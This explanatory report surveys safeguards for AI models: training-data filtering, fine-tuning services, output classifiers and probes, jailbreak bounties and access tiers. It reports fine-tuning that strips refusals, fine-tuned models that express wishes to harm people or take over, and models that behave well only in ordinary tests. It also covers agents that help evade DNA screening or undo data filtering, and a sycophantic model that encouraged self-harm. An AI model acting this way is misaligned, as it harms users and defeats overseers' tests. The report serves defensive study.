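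A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it is supplied later, and in a closed model this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect such a model to a restricted library when a trusted researcher needs it. The provider could block everyone else from the library, but not from information they can find elsewhere.

### A model may infer what is missing

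A model might also piece together removed knowledge from material that the filter left in. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI selected English documents to train GPT-2, an early language model. It still learned some basic French, apparently from short quotations in those documents. Casper and colleagues cite later work in which models inferred general facts from scattered pieces of information. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but says researchers still don't know which training content leads to which abilities.

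Biological models show signs of this. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity, without changing its weights, and used it to predict the effects of viral mutations. The correlation was 0.159, almost as high as after fine-tuning. But the same method gave about 0.10 when applied to Llama, a text model not trained on genomes, so much of the signal may have come from the examples used to fit the formula.

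Harmless data can also restore part of what a filter removes. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its predictions about viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning was still clearly better.

The best counterevidence is that the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens of other text and still scored at chance on the harder test, which suggests they hadn't inferred the missing facts. More capable models may be better at inferring them, and a filter would then have to remove a wider range of material to have the same effect.

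Some researchers have tried to do more than leave the material out. O'Brien and colleagues added documents of deliberately false biology, expecting them to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with medical knowledge. They filtered the data, then interrupted normal pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

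### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Filtering is easiest to justify when few people need the knowledge for anything good. It is harder to justify in biology, because the facts that could help someone misuse a virus can also help with vaccines. Rathi and Radford's filter slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the medical knowledge they removed, but didn't affect scores in more distant subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

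Filtering is harder still for computer security, because a programmer has to understand how a flaw works to fix it, and an attacker can use the same understanding to exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives coding as its example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, since strong coding ability is commercially valuable but can also support cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defence as an open problem. None of the filtering experiments described here dealt with computer security, so they give no direct evidence that a filter could make a model bad at attacking software while leaving it good at writing software.

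A developer could filter only narrow areas of biology and chemistry, and rely on other safeguards for computer security. For closed models, Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect a developer could add the missing material afterwards without starting again. A developer who publishes the filtered model can also use this approach, provided the capable version's weights stay private.

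## Fine-tuning a closed model through its provider

A fine-tuning service lets a customer alter a closed model without holding its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant on them and hosts it. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) describes a service in which Amazon Bedrock copies a small Anthropic model, trains the copy on the customer's data and lets only that customer use it.

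The customer has limited control over the training. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer can set how many times the training goes through the data, the size of the adapter (the set of added weights that is trained) and how fast those weights change. Google runs the job and returns an address where the customer's software can send requests.

### Who offers it now

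OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. In July OpenAI shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025, for training on example answers. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, so the closure isn't evidence that the company thought the service unsafe.

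Other companies still accept new customers. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 available only in a private preview. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Fine-tuning of a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, became generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement learning for Gemini models in preview.

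Even Gemini 3.8 Flash is a generation behind the Gemini 4 models that Google released the same month. The closed models that customers can fine-tune are therefore mostly older or smaller ones, which limits what a model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests could do.

### The 2023 experiment

The first well-known evidence that customers could undo a closed model's refusals came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on their own computers. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 different harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

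| Model | As released | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. It lost more of its refusals than Llama did after training on ten examples, which adjusted Llama's weights only five times. The two models went through different training procedures, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were weaker to begin with, but it does show that keeping the model's weights private had not protected its refusals.

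The models also answered kinds of harmful request that the training examples hadn't covered. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that the fine-tuning had removed guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

Harmless data weakened refusals too, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of general instructions and answers, the harmful share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A second collection, Dolly, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Cao and colleagues later found the same weakness in newer open-weight models after training on general instructions.

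OpenAI was screening uploaded data in 2023, but its screen flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. When they gave GPT-4 the usage policies and asked it to judge the examples, it gave all 100 the highest harmfulness rating. A stricter screen was therefore technically possible then, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI had set its own to flag data conservatively.

### Where the provider can step in

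A provider can check the data before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that the company scans uploaded examples for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. The job fails if the scan finds anything above a set severity, which customers can't change. The developer of an open-weight model never sees what others train it on. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed on OpenAI's service that attackers can defeat the screening of uploaded data (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, 2025).

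The provider also controls the training. Microsoft uses only light fine-tuning and caps the number of examples the model processes at once. Such limits may prevent some accidental damage, because Qi and colleagues found that changing Llama's weights faster, or training it on smaller batches, generally made it less safe.

A provider could also add its own examples of refusals to every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut the share of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding between 250 and 1,000 refusals cut it from 31.8% to around 20%. Both rates were still well above the original model's. An open-weight developer can recommend the same precaution but cannot enforce it.

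Qi and colleagues also recommended testing each model after fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Microsoft now do this. OpenAI assesses every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including instructions for illicit acts, and blocks its use if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it checks for in the data. A model that answered nearly nine in ten harmful requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2023, should fail any reasonably strict test like these.

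A test might still miss a partial loss of refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently. Microsoft's four categories include no separate one for either, though OpenAI's "illicit" category should cover both. A fine-tuned model may also behave well only in ordinary tests. One that Qi and colleagues built gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% under conditions an outside tester would not have known to try.

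Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can filter its answers and close the customer's account. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* lists data screening, testing and moderation during use among the existing defences. Of these, only moderation can catch what the earlier checks missed.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version trained on secure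 code did not express such wishes.

How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

A model with emergent misalignment can produce harmful output when nobody has asked for it, unlike a model that has only lost its refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models the start of a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

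Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for ways to make money quickly. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Bad advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning erases refusals.

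Results for open-weight models vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after narrow training on medicine, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sports.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) bases these rates on eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found much less misbehaviour after training 12 open-weight models on insecure code. They ran each model twice and counted only misbehaviour beyond that of a version trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times.

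The subject of the training data probably explains part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data but never after training on insecure code.

### Why narrow training might spread

The leading explanation is that the model adopts a character. Pretraining exposes it to many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones, and later training selects the helpful assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) sets out the reasoning: an assistant that plants security flaws in a user's code is probably malicious in general, so training on such examples favours a malicious character in every context.

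Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They broke its internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for ones that grew stronger after the bad training. Strengthening one of them, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

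Schreiber and Goldstein emphasize excessive training more. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping training early enough to avoid it preserved an average of 93% of what the model would have learned. Excessive training explains when the misalignment appears more than why it takes the form it does, so the persona explanation could still be right.

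Other results suggest that the effect is less orderly than either account implies. *Position* (2026) reports that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual but harmless preferences. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on malicious code. Misalignment may therefore not require training data that suggests a malicious character.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour was sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the answers. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

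Newer models may be less prone to it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models across 13 training sets. The two most recent models were the least susceptible, though age didn't predict the ranking of the other six.

A company could cause emergent misalignment by accident if its training data contained enough bad code or bad advice. A screen for violent or hateful text isn't designed to detect either, so the provider has to rely more on how it trains and tests the variant. Schreiber and Goldstein found that slowing GPT-4o's training removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations used in practice lowered the rate of misalignment without eliminating it. Some still appeared, but only in particular contexts, including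 harmless ones, so a provider could test such a variant and find nothing wrong.

### What the provider still controls

A closed model can lose its refusals through fine-tuning much as an open-weight model can, but the provider's system-level safeguards remain. These safeguards matter more for a fine-tuned variant than for the original model, because the variant may no longer refuse harmful requests.

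The customer also can't publish the altered weights. Someone who removes a model's safeguards through fine-tuning can only share access to the result, and the provider can end that access. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, whereas an altered copy of Llama 2 from the same period will work for as long as somebody keeps the file.

None of this helps if the provider doesn't use its controls. In 2023 OpenAI received the harmful examples, trained a model on them and hosted it, and Qi and colleagues report that none of its safety measures for the service intervened. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model can look harmless in tests and still have dangerous abilities that whoever fine-tuned it knows how to bring out. To catch such a model, the provider has to rely on monitoring its use.

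Microsoft and Amazon also fine-tune open-weight models for customers, including versions of Llama. They can impose checks on that service too, but a customer who fails them can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

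## Filters around a hosted model

A provider's filters can still work when a model's refusals fail, whether a customer has fine-tuned the refusals away or someone has found a jailbreak. Most of these filters are classifiers that score content for harmfulness and flag anything above a threshold the provider sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

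### What happens on a hit

The simplest response when a filter flags a request is to block it before the model answers. If the filter flags the answer while the model is writing it, the provider can stop the answer partway through. Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, and the provider can't take back words the user has already read. An output filter therefore has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete one would be harmful.

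Sending a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions, is less disruptive to honest users than refusing it, because they still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This is a safeguard only if the weaker model is less able to help with the dangerous task.

A filter hit can also change how the main model responds to a user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests for knowledge that has both good and bad uses.

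### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution, into training data for the classifiers it uses as filters. The rules cover both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, they forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Including permitted content helps the classifiers learn where the boundary is, which limits wrongful refusals.

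A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then vary the examples by translating and rewording them, and add jailbreak attempts written by a model. They include ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to flag everything. Finally, they fine-tune language models on this data to filter inputs and outputs. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate new data.

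The output filter gives a score after every token, but each training example has only one label, for the whole answer. In simplified notation, training minimises

loss = λ · N + Σ D(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. D is small when pₜ is close to y, and the sum runs over every token. N is the usual loss for predicting text, and λ sets its weight.

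During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the current estimate, pₜ, with the highest estimate so far. This matches the filter in use, where one estimate above the threshold ends the answer and a lower one later can't restart it.

### Results for the 2025 filters

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

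The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product. The contest also exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the contestants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The contestants had written these prompts to beat a guarded model, often changing the question in the process, so the small effect of refusal training is weak evidence of how well it handles plain harmful requests.

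A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, on kinds of attempt left out of its training data. This was a weaker test than the contest, because nobody was adapting the attempts to the new filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A version with the contest's broader rules refused about 1.74% of traffic, so how often honest users are refused depends partly on how many subjects the filters cover.

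Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success may not help an attacker much, because making a weapon involves many steps. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each answer. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and the attacker can't try again. In practice, a jailbreak that works for one step may work for the next, so the true figure could be much higher.

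### Cheaper filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later designs. The 2025 output filter scored an answer without the request, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. Its replacement scores the request and answer together, which is more accurate but uses 50% more compute than the old pair of filters.

To reduce the computing required, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks all the traffic and passes on about 10%. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the small classifier can be much less precise.

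The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity:

p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of numbers that the model's layers produce at the current token, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. A single token can get a high score by accident, so they smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens.

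The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to be wrong about different prompts. Two language-model classifiers agree more closely, so combining them helps less.

In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

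| Design | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious jailbreaks / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the separate filters still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 test, the newest design would add less than 1%.

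There is weaker evidence that the newest design is harder to beat. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the difference must have a cause other than the new design, such as different thresholds or rules.

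Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a small false-alarm rate means

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates. The traffic and catch rate are invented, but the false-alarm rates are roughly those of Anthropic's prototype, its 2025 follow-up and its newest design.

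| False-alarm rate | Honest requests flagged per day | Harmful requests caught | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | about 4.4 million | 950 | 0.02% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 950 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 950 | 16% |

Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, about five of every six flagged requests are harmless. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a provider that banned people after one flag would mostly ban honest customers. Providers can learn more from patterns over time.

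False alarms fall unevenly on users. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter raised refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, so a chemist may be blocked repeatedly by a filter that most users never notice. If false alarms were spread evenly, they would hardly matter to any one person. Someone who sent 50 requests a day would meet one about every 40 days at a rate of 0.05%, or about every five days at 0.38%.

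Biologists have the same problem. SecureBio, which independently tests AI models for biological risks, has a set of 542 prompts that includes hazardous and harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond over time. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of these prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so the model should answer a larger share of everyday biology questions. The rise means that error rates published at a model's release may soon be out of date.

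### Layers that hide one another's failures

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that one can catch what another misses. But one layer can work so well in tests that nobody notices a large hole in another.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) compares versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards. One test asks an AI agent to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The table shows how often each version refused.

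| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biology classifiers and no refusal training for biology | 0% |
| Early version with refusal training, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with refusal training, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off, so the early version's 2.1% refusal rate was a sharp decline. The model was also good at the task, as the version without safeguards scored 69.8%. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio points out that the same help might work for a dangerous sequence.

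SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied the updated version that refused every request. The model became publicly available on November 17.

Someone who tested only the production versions would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked every request. Two layers combine as follows:

share of harmful requests answered = share the classifiers miss × share of those that the model answers

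Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of harmful requests. If the model refuses all of those, no harmful request gets an answer. If it refuses only 2.1% of them, 0.98% of all harmful requests get an answer. The two systems would look almost the same in a small test but behave very differently if the classifiers failed. A jailbreak could defeat the classifiers, and SecureBio notes that a provider may also switch them off for trusted users.

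Multiplying the failure rates of the classifiers and the model can make the combined system look stronger than it is. The model's failure rate has to be measured on requests that have already got past the classifiers, and a prompt that fools one layer may be more likely to fool the other. A model that refuses 99% of ordinary harmful requests might refuse far fewer of those. Providers therefore need to test each layer alone and then test the whole system against people who are trying to beat it.

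The result is also relevant to open-weight models, because a version without its classifiers is close to what someone would get by downloading the weights. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, the only safeguard left on this task would have been the one that refused 2.1% of requests.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers it obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

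However, some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert used a publicly known weakness to defeat the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes. Defeating the second model's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

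These two models are not typical of the industry. Companies guard especially heavily against biological misuse, and AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some harmful requests got answers without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly more robust, and in data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI concluded that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

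In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. All four models are closed, so keeping the weights private was not enough to protect Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

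In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, testers defeated the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, but about as fast as those of poorly defended closed ones. Developers of closed models can run strong filters around them, but some do this much better than others.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of security. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need fewer hours of skilled work. The main obstacles would be the cost of running the tool and the risk of the provider noticing.

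Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A provider can therefore make such an attacker's job harder by limiting failed attempts or closing the account, even if the filter doesn't improve.

Results like these are hard to combine. Anthropic counts serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts, AISI measures expert time, and FAR.AI estimates cost in dollars. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

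Imperfect filters can still be worth having. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. The length of the delay depends partly on how soon open-weight models reach the same level.

### Filters published with open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter published with it. When someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, its provider can retrain the filter and apply it to every later request. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish an improved filter, but it will protect only the services whose operators install it.

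## Access controls and the power to withdraw a model

Access controls determine who may use a model and which of its capabilities each user gets, whereas filters screen individual requests. This difference matters most when harmless and harmful requests look alike. A security engineer fixing a software flaw may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it. A filter applied only to the text of the question has to allow both requests or block both, but a provider that knows who is asking can answer only the engineer.

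Managed access means limiting a model or capability to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), treats it as the foundation for other safeguards. A provider can monitor use and keep its filters in place only while people have to go through the provider to reach the model.

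### Identity, location and volume

The simplest identity check is to verify an email address or phone number automatically. A provider can also ask for proof that the user belongs to a relevant institution. For riskier biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest a video call or government-issued identification, plus evidence that the user is a working scientist, such as publications. For the riskiest tools, they suggest that the provider also check the user's project, for example by reviewing grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

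Carter and Butchello borrowed much of their proposal from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, a stricter check than any Carter and Butchello propose.

Every access check turns away some legitimate applicants. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One expert they interviewed wanted a person to decide who gets access instead of an automated system. Human review costs money, and a university laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even a simple registration system running for years.

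Regional limits block users in particular places. They are easier to apply than identity checks, but a user's location doesn't establish their nationality or who they work for.

Usage limits cap how much each account can do, which slows down bulk use and makes it easier to notice. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting each user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour, and a provider could ask its heaviest users for more proof of identity. Usage limits don't identify anyone, so they depend on identity checks to stop one person from using many accounts. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need almost three years to collect a million answers, but someone with 1,000 accounts could do it in a day.

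Trust tiers combine these controls, giving more capability to users who pass more checks. They can also restrict users. GPT-6 Astra, for example, applies stricter refusals to flagged users.

### Tiers for biological tools

In Carter and Butchello's framework, the required checks depend on how dangerous a tool is and whether users get the model itself or only a hosted service.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
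|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
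| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, hosting a tool lets the developer relax the checks by one step, because the developer can still monitor use and cut users off. Hosting can also widen access, since users don't need their own hardware or the skill to set up the model. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, while people with academic or other noncommercial affiliations can download the weights.

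The risk levels are a matter of judgement. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established way to assess how much a biological tool could help someone who misused it, and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. A tool placed one level too low would go to people nobody had properly checked.

The framework's controls are also weaker for downloaded models, because a licence can forbid recipients to share a model but can't physically stop them. For the two highest levels, Carter and Butchello suggest signed agreements, or letting approved users work with the weights on protected computers that block export.

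### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

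Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements. This number of flaws is evidence that defenders benefited from early access, but it doesn't show how much misuse the restriction prevented, which would be much harder to measure.

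A week later, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked many requests about computer security. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in less than three months, Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model to offering a public version.

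Anthropic could divide its users this way only because it hosted the model. But an attacker who takes over a trusted partner's account gets the less guarded version.

OpenAI has its own tiered programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black propose that AI companies use similar programmes to restrict help with modifying potentially dangerous biological models. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to partly undo the data filtering in the genome model Evo 2. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The altered model's improvement on viruses held back from the training data wasn't statistically significant, and other public models already did better at some of the relevant tasks. The experiment is better evidence that coding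 agents make such work easier than that the altered model was dangerous.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that policies at some AI companies were slowing the public's access to agents that use biological AI tools.

### Taking a model back

A provider that hosts a model can replace it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluation then found the updated model to be excessively sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily, and found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users didn't have to install anything or know about the problem. But people had used the faulty version before the rollback, so the power to withdraw a model doesn't replace testing it before release.

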